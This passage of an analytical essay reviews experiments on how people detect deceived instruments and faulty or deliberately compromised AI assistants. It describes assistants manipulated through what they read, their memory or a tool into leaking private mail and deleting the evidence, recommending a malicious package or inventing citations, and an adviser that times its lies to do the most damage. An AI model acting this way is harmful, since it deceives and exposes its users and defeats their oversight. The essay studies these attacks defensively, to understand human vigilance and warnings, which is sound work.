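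The last few hours show how people fit evidence to where they already believe they are. The chief officer mistook another buoy for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes because it appeared on the radar about where he expected that one to be. The second officer, who had the next watch, did not see the following buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. He changed nothing when lookouts reported lights that should not have been there and, near the end, blue and white water ahead. The investigators blamed poor training and the design of the equipment as well as overreliance on automation.

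When the bookkeeper asks the assistant to confirm the account number, or looks it up in a supplier list the assistant maintains, she is doing the equivalent of the hourly plot. The telephone number she wrote down two years ago gives her an independent check, like Loran-C.

### Operators whose instruments were deceived

Unlike a loose cable, an attacker can choose a plausible false reading and send it when the operator is busy, so experiments with deliberate deception are a better guide to compromised assistants than accidental failures are.

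Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, had 30 airline pilots fly short trips in a desktop simulator while an attacker interfered with three systems by radio. Each pilot flew alone, after one practice flight. All held or had recently held a qualification for the Airbus A320. They knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which attacks to expect or when.

| False information | What pilots did at first | What gave it away | What they did later |
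|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings about aircraft that did not exist | All but one obeyed the instructions to climb or descend | The number of warnings, the odd movements of the aircraft, and controllers who could not see it | 15 reduced the system to simple traffic notices and 11 switched it off |
| A warning of ground dead ahead, shortly before landing | 20 broke off the landing, 10 landed | A clear view and certainty about their position | 11 of the 20 switched the system off and landed |
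| A radio beam that led to a point too far down the runway | 26 broke off the landing, 4 corrected by eye and landed | Lights beside the runway that show the correct angle | 20 used another landing aid or only the sideways part of the radio beam, and 6 landed by eye |

Most pilots eventually noticed that something was wrong, but how soon depended on whether they had an independent source of information. With the false beam, everything seemed normal until they came out of the cloud and could see the lights. They broke off the approach on average 930 feet up and 1.1 miles from touchdown, with little more than a minute to go. Some said that in very poor visibility they might have noticed far too late.

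Pilots who noticed a problem often could not identify its cause. Eleven gave up the whole radio landing system because they could not tell which part of it was wrong, while eight worked out that only the vertical guidance was affected and kept using the rest. Some correctly blamed the ground equipment and continued to trust the aircraft. The false collision warnings took longest to identify, and no checklist existed for them. Before pilots turned the system down, they followed an average of 4.5 instructions to climb or descend, making steep climbs and dives to avoid aircraft that were not there. Two pilots flew back to where they had started.

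The pilots largely treated the attacks as faults. Smith and colleagues think this is broadly right, because in either case the pilot needs to land the aircraft safely by other means. That is hard to dispute for a pilot in the air, but treating an attack as a fault works less well with an AI assistant, because a planted note may stay in its memory and manipulate it again next month.

The last column of the table shows that in each attack at least a third of the pilots stopped using the affected system altogether, including two systems that exist to prevent fatal crashes. An attacker can thus get people to remove their own protection by sending a stream of false warnings. Most of these pilots had good reasons, since they could see the ground or knew the area and found the warnings dangerously distracting. One compared the collision warnings to crying wolf. None of the 12 who eventually switched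 off the ground warning said they would trust it again later in the flight. Users could similarly learn to dismiss an AI assistant's security warnings if it keeps interrupting them with groundless ones.

These pilots noticed a great deal, but they were expecting an attack and got one on every flight after the practice run. The study therefore doesn't show how often they would notice an attack in ordinary work, or how often they would blame an attacker for an ordinary fault.

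A drone experiment did include false alarms. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could help detect drones that an attacker had led astray with counterfeit GPS signals. Thirty-six people each supervised three or six simulated drones at a time while counting road junctions in the drones' camera images. Occasional messages warned that a drone might have been hijacked, and the operator had to decide whether it had been. Operators could compare the map, which showed the position the drone reported, with the camera image, which did not depend on GPS. If the map put the drone over a river but the camera showed a housing estate, the reported position was false.

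Operators recognised 78 per cent of the real hijackings and wrongly confirmed 16 per cent of the false alarms. That gives a d′ of about 1.8, nearly the same as the 1.9 in the bookkeeper example. Their only training in detection was a tutorial and a practice session. People who took longer over a decision were right less often, perhaps because the hard cases took longer. Zhu and colleagues identified two main strategies for checking a suspected hijack, but found no significant difference in accuracy between them.

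The messages made the operators' alarms much more reliable. Eight out of every fifteen messages were genuine, so when an operator declared a drone hijacked, the chance that he was right was about 85 per cent. If the same person had looked for hijackings without any message, at a base rate of one in a thousand, only about one in 200 of his alarms would have been right, and he would also have had to remember to look. The experiment measured how well people confirm a suspicion that somebody else has raised. This is the third step in the chain from suspicion to action. The first step had already been taken for the operators, and they had a useful check close at hand.

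*Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (2021) tested 20 intensive care nurses in a German hospital simulation. Each nurse looked after three patients during a simulated routine shift while an attacker took over one patient monitor after another. An alarm sounded and the screen showed dangerously low blood pressure, but the patient said that he felt well. By the end, 12 of the 20 nurses had realised that the monitors were wrong. The nurses who did well used analogue instruments more often and showed fewer signs of stress.

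Forty per cent is a high miss rate for professionals with a talking patient in front of them. But a nurse who sees a critical reading has good reason to act on it first, because treating a false alarm usually does less harm than ignoring a real one. In this case, though, treatment for low blood pressure can harm someone whose pressure is normal. Clinicians also have little to prepare them for the possibility that the device itself may be giving false readings. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* reports that health care staff had gaps in their knowledge of how vulnerable medical technology is, and little confidence in handling such a case.

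Experience may even increase the trust that an attacker relies on. For *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), Durieux, Taylor and colleagues recruited 30 student pilots, from beginners to holders of commercial licences, and fed false navigation data to one of the two screens in a simulated light aircraft. Before the flight, the most advanced students expressed more confidence in GPS than the others. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold), but it fits what Parasuraman and Manzey found about expertise.

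Their scenarios also show how an attack can suggest a wrong explanation for its effects. In one, the indicated speed fell to zero shortly after take-off, which Durieux and colleagues expected students to read as an engine failure. This scenario is somewhat artificial, because real aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure, not GPS. In another, a student who looked only at the main screen would have flown to the wrong airport. The moving map on the second screen still showed the true position, but nothing told the student to compare the two.

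### From the cockpit to the inbox

Users of AI assistants resemble these operators most in how they spend their attention. They delegate a job and turn to other work, the assistant is usually right, and manipulation is rare. Each of these conditions lowered detection in the older experiments, and all three are present when people use a good assistant. There is little reason to think that language models have changed this part of human psychology, but measuring the size of the effect will require experiments with assistants themselves.

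Independent checks are valuable with AI assistants too. Runway lights, a drone's camera and an analogue instrument all worked because the attacker had not tampered with them and the operator could consult them in seconds. Many checks on the *Royal Majesty* shared a source with the error, and they made its officers more confident.

In most other respects the operators had an easier task than the bookkeeper. The pilots had licences and years of simulator practice in handling faults, and the student who had only a tutorial was told what kind of attack to look for. People can connect an assistant to their email without passing any test. Cockpits and hospital wards also have second instruments, and the people who work there know how to compare the readings. For many of an assistant's tasks, the user has no second instrument and can check the result only by doing the work again herself.

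The operators also watched for a narrow set of events, and they had known values to check against, such as the normal range for blood pressure or a runway's position on a chart. An assistant may draft a letter, choose a hotel and tidy a spreadsheet within ten minutes, and there is no normal range for a hotel recommendation. An assistant's output can also come with reasons, unlike a gauge reading. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the travel assistant gave orderly reasons for preferring the attacker's company, so a user who looked for an explanation would have found a plausible one.

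Every deceived operator described here also had a false alarm, position or pressure reading to look at. A user whose assistant copies her inbox to a stranger and then summarises it correctly has nothing false to look at. The figures of 12 nurses in 20 and 78 per cent of hijacked drones do not measure her chances of noticing, and as estimates for visible errors they are more likely to be too high than too low.

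Users of AI assistants usually have an advantage over pilots in that they have more time. A pilot on a false glide path has about a minute to decide and cannot stop the aircraft while he thinks, but most office work can wait. A bookkeeper can leave a payment until the afternoon and call the supplier first, provided her AI assistant doesn't have permission to send it.

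## Experiments with AI assistants that make mistakes

An AI assistant's ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch than errors caused by manipulation, because nobody is trying to hide them. Researchers who study ordinary mistakes often plant them so that they know the right answer, but they don't hide the evidence or adapt to the user's checks. If people miss many of these mistakes, they are unlikely to do better against someone who is trying to deceive them.

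### Where the checks went wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed step by step how people checked an AI assistant's code. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an assistant that writes code directly into the user's file. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect, which made an automatic test fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the test did not detect. Participants had to pass the test before submitting their work, but the researchers had warned them that it covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

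In one task, the code had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The defective version left out cancelled charges correctly but didn't subtract refunds. If a member paid $40 and got $40 back, it gave a total of $40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the error, and neither would a sensible test such as adding a cancelled charge. The participant had to test a refund or notice in the code that refunds were never subtracted.

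The researchers had usable results for 71 silent defects. Participants went beyond the required test in 65 of these cases. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes, at least one of them by reading the code and correcting it directly, bringing the total to 28 out of 71, or 39 per cent.

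In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never had any revealing evidence to interpret. Five participants had the evidence but did not see what it meant, and four saw the problem but failed to repair it. Between suspicion and action, participants failed most often at choosing a useful check. Those who ran a useful check read the result correctly six times in seven.

Some participants let the agent decide what to check. One copied the instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues think this can be useful if the user understands what the tests cover. But an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write a test with the same misunderstanding, much as the displays on the *Royal Majesty* repeated the GPS receiver's error. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never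 tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this and saw the code fail.

Success also depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first status report instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
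| Waiting list | Kept the first request in the file instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class times and 6.1 on the billing, but only one of them fixed the defect in the class times. Most people know what a refund should do to a bill, whereas the error in the class times was a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been "less than". The overall figure of 39 per cent therefore depends as much on these six defects as on the people who looked for them, and a different six could easily have produced 20 or 60 per cent.

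### Sure and wrong

After each task, participants rated their confidence that their solution met all the requirements. When they had missed a silent defect, 79 per cent of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones, so a participant's confidence was almost useless for judging whether the code worked.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. A user might therefore learn more by asking herself "Did I check this result more carefully than usual?" than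 by asking "Do I feel sure of it?" The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because people gave the ratings afterwards, and someone who has just found a defect has good reason to think she was thorough.

The time people took is similarly hard to interpret. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62 per cent against 43), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures, and eye movements did so unreliably, so a device that warns users when their attention slips is still some way off.

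A larger experiment on a narrower task found the same gap between confidence and detection. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) asked 86 programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge whether assertions were correct. Assertions are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. Some software researchers hope that people will review a short assertion instead of a long program. The participants recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not they were right.

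Because this experiment included correct cases, it gives a false-alarm rate. Participants flagged 49.0 per cent of the incorrect assertions and 26.1 per cent of the correct ones, so

d′ = z(0.490) − z(0.261) = −0.025 + 0.640 ≈ 0.6.

This value is rough because it pools people of different skill, but it is only a third of the sensitivity assumed for the bookkeeper. If 1 in 20 assertions were wrong, about 1 in 11 of these programmers' objections would be justified.

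People did worst on a program that lists the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion failed to remove repeats from the first list, and only 10 per cent of the people who saw it noticed the mistake. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the program correctly returned a single 1, but the assertion required two and raised an error. In follow-up sessions, ten other programmers thought aloud while they judged assertions. They did well when they could match each condition in the assertion to one in the program's description, and poorly when they relied on intuition. They used intuition at least partly in 12 of their 50 judgements, and seven of those were wrong.

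All the incorrect assertions were real mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be no easier to spot. Kaufman and colleagues had planned to test whether explanations help. When they began the analysis, they noticed that whether an assertion was correct had a larger effect. That effect is too large to dismiss as chance, but the experiment would be worth repeating with current models.

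People judged an assertion no better with an accurate plain-English description than with no description. When the description left out one of the assertion's conditions, they were right 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent with no description, yet they were more confident. The difference between those two figures is not statistically significant, but accuracy was significantly lower than with accurate descriptions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. The results with incomplete descriptions give the idea some support, at least among programmers.

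### Whose experience counts

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and people who often delegated long tasks to an agent were no more thorough or successful than people who rarely did. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they had rated their own skill, so the exact percentages are unreliable. It is unsurprising that more skilled programmers did better, since a person has to know what correct code looks like to notice a defect.

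Kaufman and colleagues studied more than twice as many people and found no sign that experience, knowledge of Python or use of language models predicted accuracy. Both results may be right. The silent defects violated stated requirements, so a skilled programmer could test for them by running the code. Checking an assertion takes careful logic about a single line, which many years of ordinary programming may not exercise.

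Wrong AI suggestions misled experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones, but still lowered their accuracy considerably. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 per cent with correct suggestions to 20 per cent with wrong ones. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Radiologists who would very probably have judged most of these images correctly on their own followed the wrong suggestions instead.

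### Doctors with a chatbot's advice

The radiologists received only a category, but a language model can also give arguments for its diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of how doctors handle such advice when some of it is wrong, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported the results. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

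Three doctors scored the participants' reasoning without knowing who was in which group. The group with unchanged advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with faulty advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. The loss occurred even though using the advice was optional and only about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

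The trial can't show how much of this loss was automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. A doctor who distrusted the faulty recommendation and worked alone would still tend to score below a colleague whose assistant had supplied the right answer. The medical studies that Goddard and colleagues pooled compared wrong advice with no advice, which is a better test of whether an assistant makes people perform worse. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone had taken it, but it does show that faulty advice could still do considerable harm afterward.

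A smaller experiment comes closer to the bookkeeper's work, because it involved email-like messages. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and looked at what the doctors changed before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, and 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. So some doctors edited a faulty draft without adequately correcting the error, and a record of edits would make them look like careful reviewers. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

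Information from outside the assistant can help users perform better when its advice is unreliable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy score. The score averaged ratings from three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the diagnostic task than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received both aids together, the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

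The traffic light directs a doctor's attention to the cases that need it, as the warning messages did for the drone operators. It should work best when the assistant makes a mistake that other models would not. A planted falsehood is a harder case, since other models that read the same email may well make the same mistake.

### After a failure

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they had noticed they were being careless only when something visibly went wrong. One, whose assistant had cited an article that did not exist, said the failure "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some idea of how long people stay more careful after such a failure.

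Participants who had just dealt with an obvious defect fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects they met on the next task. When a single correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. An assistant that usually works well would produce a long run of correct tasks after each visible failure, so if this result holds up, seeing an obvious defect would help users catch silent ones only briefly. Some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. However, the second figure comes from just six people, and across all task orders, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already seen an obvious one. The fading effect is a reasonable guess that needs a larger experiment.

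Participants improved more clearly between the two rounds of the experiment. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8 per cent (10 of 36) to 51.4 per cent (18 of 35). They did not check more often, since more than nine in ten had already done some extra check in the first round. The best-supported gain was in recognising defects. When participants had evidence that revealed a defect, they understood it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They also chose useful checks in 57 per cent of cases, up from 42 per cent, though that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

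The experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, because by the second round everyone had received feedback and practised on three tasks, and no group practised without feedback. Feedback may also have changed what people thought the experiment was about. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. That could be a shift in the criterion with no gain in sensitivity, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate that would distinguish the two. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 on the silent defects to 4.09.

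In this experiment, four tasks in six had a defect and two in six had a silent one. A good assistant fails much less often, and people miss more when targets are rare, as Wolfe's luggage searchers did, so the 39 per cent detection rate is probably too high for everyday work. However, people may check more carefully when the stakes are higher. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that higher stakes would have prompted more checking, and the bookkeeper may well look harder at a large payment than a student looks at an imaginary class schedule. Even so, participants knew that the researchers were recording their screens and eye movements, so they were probably not careless.

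### The effort of checking

Checking AI output also tires people. Fan, Liu and colleagues had 60 people complete three Python tasks, with no AI and with three forms of help from the same language model: suggestions within the code, a chat window and structured prompts. *When Help Hurts*, the CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, reports that AI help reduced the workload, sped up the work and made the code more correct, but stress and fatigue rose over successive tasks. The researchers combined signs of effort, including failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting and pauses, into a measure they called verification load. This measure statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue.

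The researchers observed verification load but did not vary it, so this does not prove that checking caused the fatigue. Failed runs and rewriting can also be signs of a difficult task. Pauses are ambiguous too, because Dissanayake and colleagues' participants paused more when they succeeded. Careful checking may well be both more effective and more tiring, in which case a user who checks well in the morning may not do so in the afternoon. Fan and colleagues' experiment mostly covered a single session, so it cannot show what happens over weeks.

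Help from an AI may not reduce the workload of understanding existing code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that cognitive workload was higher with AI assistance, with no sign that familiarity with Java made a difference. Unlike an assistant that writes code, one that explains it saves the user no writing and gives them more to read.

The estimate of one minute for the bookkeeper to check each task now looks too low. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, programmers took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. At 123 seconds each, checking 5,000 tasks a year would take about 170 hours instead of 83. The programmers still missed half of the errors, even though each had only a short program and an assertion to read.

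## Experiments with deliberately compromised assistants

People missed many ordinary mistakes in AI output even though nobody was hiding them. Li and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first large experiment on the harder case, in which an outsider has manipulated the assistant to act against its user. They measured separately whether people noticed anything odd and whether they could say what had happened. Other experiments, with poisoned coding assistants, a hostile trivia partner and a chatbot designed to sell books, cover some of what theirs left out.

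### Three tasks, all compromised

Li and colleagues recruited 329 people online and kept 303, dropping those who rushed, ignored the instructions or gave nonsense answers. Most had a university degree, and half used language models every day. Each participant received a role and a goal, such as picking the best applicant from a set of CVs, and worked through three of nine office and everyday tasks in 20 to 25 minutes. The researchers encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks and did not present the study as a security test.

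The researchers had compromised the assistant in every task, five through what it read, three through its memory and one through a tool. Some of the results were plainly visible. A letter-writing assistant put the German spelling "Universität" into an English cover letter, and a medical assistant reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. Others were easier to miss, such as when a secretarial assistant arranged a health appointment and then mentioned the user's recent heart surgery in a flight booking.

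The questionnaire asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the assistant's work. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants counted as having identified the attack only if they also described it correctly in their own words.

| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed anything odd | Described the attack correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
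| Static notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Persistent reminder | Beside every answer | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| Interrupting alert | When the output was suspicious; the user had to acknowledge it | 25.0% | 17.2% |

(In one passage the paper labels both 2.7 and 17.2 per cent as rates of noticing. But its introduction and conclusion give 2.7 per cent as the rate of correct identification, so 17.2 per cent is presumably the matching figure for the alert.)

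The paper's summary presents 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but the numbers fit a share of tasks. According to its tables, 183 people saw the static notice, and no whole number of them makes 8.6 per cent. They did 549 tasks, however, and 47 of 549 is 8.6 per cent. The other two rates correspond to 36 of 180 tasks and 45 of 180. The total is 128 of 909 tasks, which matches the paper's overall rate of 14.1 per cent. Most attacks therefore went unnoticed, but another table shows that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, noticed something at least once. The 28 per cent may matter more in an office where one person's report can protect everyone.

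The text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the tables give group sizes of 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the researchers did not simply divide people at random into equal thirds, and the groups may have differed from the start. The gap between 8.6 and 25 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but some of it could come from differences between the people in each group. The study also had no group without a warning, though the static notice comes close, since only 24 per cent of the people shown it noticed it.

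A more serious weakness is that no participant ever worked with a clean assistant. Dissanayake and colleagues gave their programmers some tasks in which the code was correct, but Li and colleagues have nothing comparable, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. Language models produce odd results without any help from attackers, and a careful person might easily answer "unsure" about one clean task in twenty. In that case, sensitivity with the static notice would be

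d′ = z(0.086) − z(0.05) = −1.366 + 1.645 ≈ 0.28,

which is very little. With the same false-alarm rate, the alert group would have a d′ of about 0.97. But an alert would probably make people suspicious of clean work too. If it led them to answer "yes" or "unsure" about 20 per cent of clean tasks, their d′ would be only about 0.17.

The correct descriptions are better evidence that the alert helped, because nervousness alone wouldn't enable someone to describe an attack correctly. Among tasks where people noticed something, they described the attack correctly in about a third with the static notice and about two thirds with the alert. The alert may have helped more because it appears next to the suspicious output and shows people where to look.

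### What the alerts could not do

The alert made a large difference in some tasks and a small one in others:

| Task | What was wrong | Noticed with static notice | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The assistant invented its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | A word had a German spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel | A competitor's price was $10 too high | 7.9% | 15% |
| Mail | The assistant sent private details to a stranger and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

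Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. People can quickly look over a letter or a search result, but checking an itinerary or an email's authenticity takes more attention than they can spare mid-task.

Only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so 15 per cent means about three people. But the tasks came in fixed sets of three, which strengthens the comparison because the same 20 or so people did both the search and mail tasks. About ten of them noticed something in the search task, but only three did in the mail task. Another 20 or so people did both the letter and travel tasks, where the figures were about eight and three. Differences between people therefore can't explain the pattern.

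Missing evidence may explain participants' failure to notice the attacks at least as well as overload does. After the mail assistant had deleted its message to the stranger, a participant could read the whole inbox and find nothing wrong. To catch the false fare, she needed to know the competitor's real one. An alert can prompt the bookkeeper to check, but it can't restore a message that her assistant has deleted. Some of the 9.3 per cent who noticed something odd in the mail task without an alert may also have been reacting to something other than the attack, which is another reason to want clean tasks for comparison.

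Alerting users to suspicious output also requires software that has already detected the problem. Every task in this experiment contained an attack, so participants had no chance to learn, as they would in ordinary use, that alerts are often false. Suppose the bookkeeper's software detects 90 per cent of manipulations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean tasks. If 1 task in 1,000 is manipulated, only about 1 alert in 12 is genuine. When a detection is near certain, the software can block the action without asking her. Her judgement adds something only in doubtful cases, where false alarms are likely to be most common.

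Participants who missed the attacks often trusted AI more after the experiment than before it, and the increase was larger among those who had seen reminders or alerts. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants apparently took the warnings as a sign that somebody had designed the system carefully. It is reasonable to feel safer because a system has safeguards, but the alert group was being warned of a current danger.

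Li and colleagues argue that users appreciate useful interruptions, because the alert group rated the experience as the most pleasant. But the ratings within that group point the other way, since people who missed the attacks despite the alert gave an average of 4.59 out of 5, while people who noticed one gave 3.96. A company that judged its warnings by customer satisfaction could easily choose the wrong ones.

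### Why people missed the attacks

From participants' written comments, Li and colleagues drew six patterns of thought:

- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrated so hard on the job that they had no attention left for security.
- Partial verification: they checked the first few results and, if those were right, trusted the rest.
- Utility override: they knew of risks but set them aside because the assistant saved so much work.
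- Transparency preference: they took a warning as a mark of a trustworthy system.
- Algorithmic adherence: they assumed that an assistant that performs well must also be safe.
- Vigilance degradation: they became less careful as good results accumulated.

Psychologists who studied autopilots would have recognized most of these patterns. Tunnelling resembles what happened to people who had to watch gauges while flying by hand, and the last two are closely related to automation bias and complacency. Partial verification can be reasonable, since auditors also check samples, but it fails here because an attacker may spoil only one result and leave the sample intact.

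Li and colleagues also arrange some of the patterns in a sequence in which people discover how useful the assistant is, check it less, keep succeeding, trust it more and finally defer to it entirely. This is plausible, but the evidence is remarks that different people made after a single short session. Researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks to show that one step leads to the next.

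*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) gives a better view of how trust changes during an attack. In the study, 75 students played a trivia game in teams of three, and each team had an AI adviser. In each of 25 rounds, the players answered a question, saw the adviser's answer, discussed it and divided points among themselves and the adviser according to whom they believed. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the adviser was right 75 per cent of the time. For the next fifteen, it timed its lies to do the most damage, and the teams' scores fell.

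The players gave the adviser's answers fewer points as its failures accumulated, and they lowered their opinion of it faster than their opinion of one another. They could do this without realizing it was hostile, because an adviser that seemed merely bad at trivia also deserved fewer points. But the game showed them the correct answer after every round, and the bookkeeper gets no such feedback. If her assistant behaves well for ten days and forwards her mail for the next fifteen, all twenty-five days may look the same to her, giving her no reason to trust it less.

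In Li and colleagues' experiment, the people who noticed something odd had started with slightly less trust in AI than those who did not (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96), and more of them had known an AI system to go wrong (81 per cent, compared with 65). Li and colleagues call this a "security mindset". People noticed something odd in 24 per cent of tasks where they rated the assistant's result as inconsistent with their expectations, and in 7 per cent of the others. The figures for low and high trust in the result were nearly the same.

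These ratings can't show what makes people notice attacks, because participants gave them after the task, in the same questionnaire that asked whether anything was odd. Someone who has spotted a German word in an English letter will naturally say that the letter was not what she expected, so her low rating is a result of noticing. What people had said about themselves beforehand did little to predict whether they would notice anything. Those who were confident of spotting problems in AI output noticed something in 8.0 per cent of tasks, and less confident people in 8.9 per cent.

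The questionnaire also casts doubt on another of the paper's conclusions. Participants rated the false depression score as the most serious of the nine attacks, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it in only 7.3 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues infer that people recognise a risky task but don't act any more safely. But the question about seriousness first told participants what the manipulation had been, so the rating shows how bad they thought it was once they knew. If participants filled in the questionnaires one after another, these disclosures would also have made them more suspicious when answering about later tasks, and the rates of noticing would be too high. Many participants said they would be more careful in future, but this doesn't show that they had become better at detecting manipulation.

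### Do experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed attacks less often than other people. The rates for professionals and others were 6.8 and 9.6 per cent with the static notice, 18.4 and 21.5 per cent with the reminder, and 22.2 and 26.5 per cent with the alert. Professionals had the lower rate in all three cases, but the paper reports no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

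The percentages correspond to 44 of 357 tasks for the professionals and 84 of 552 for everyone else. In a standard test that allows for the three kinds of warning, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests, because the test treats one person's three answers as if they came from three people. The most dramatic result came when the assistant recommended a malicious software package. No professional noticed, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others, but those percentages correspond to 0 of 22 people and 3 of 37.

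The two groups probably also did different tasks. Li and colleagues gave the set containing both coding tasks and the medical task to people with relevant backgrounds. They also recommended the coding tasks to anyone with more than three years of coding experience, so some of the "general users" in those tasks may have been good programmers. Given all this, the results don't support the claim that expertise makes people worse, only the weaker claim that being a technical professional gave no visible advantage. That is compatible with Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that skilled programmers fixed more silent defects, because their participants had a specification to test the code against, and knowing how to write code isn't enough to tell whether a fare or a package is what it appears to be.

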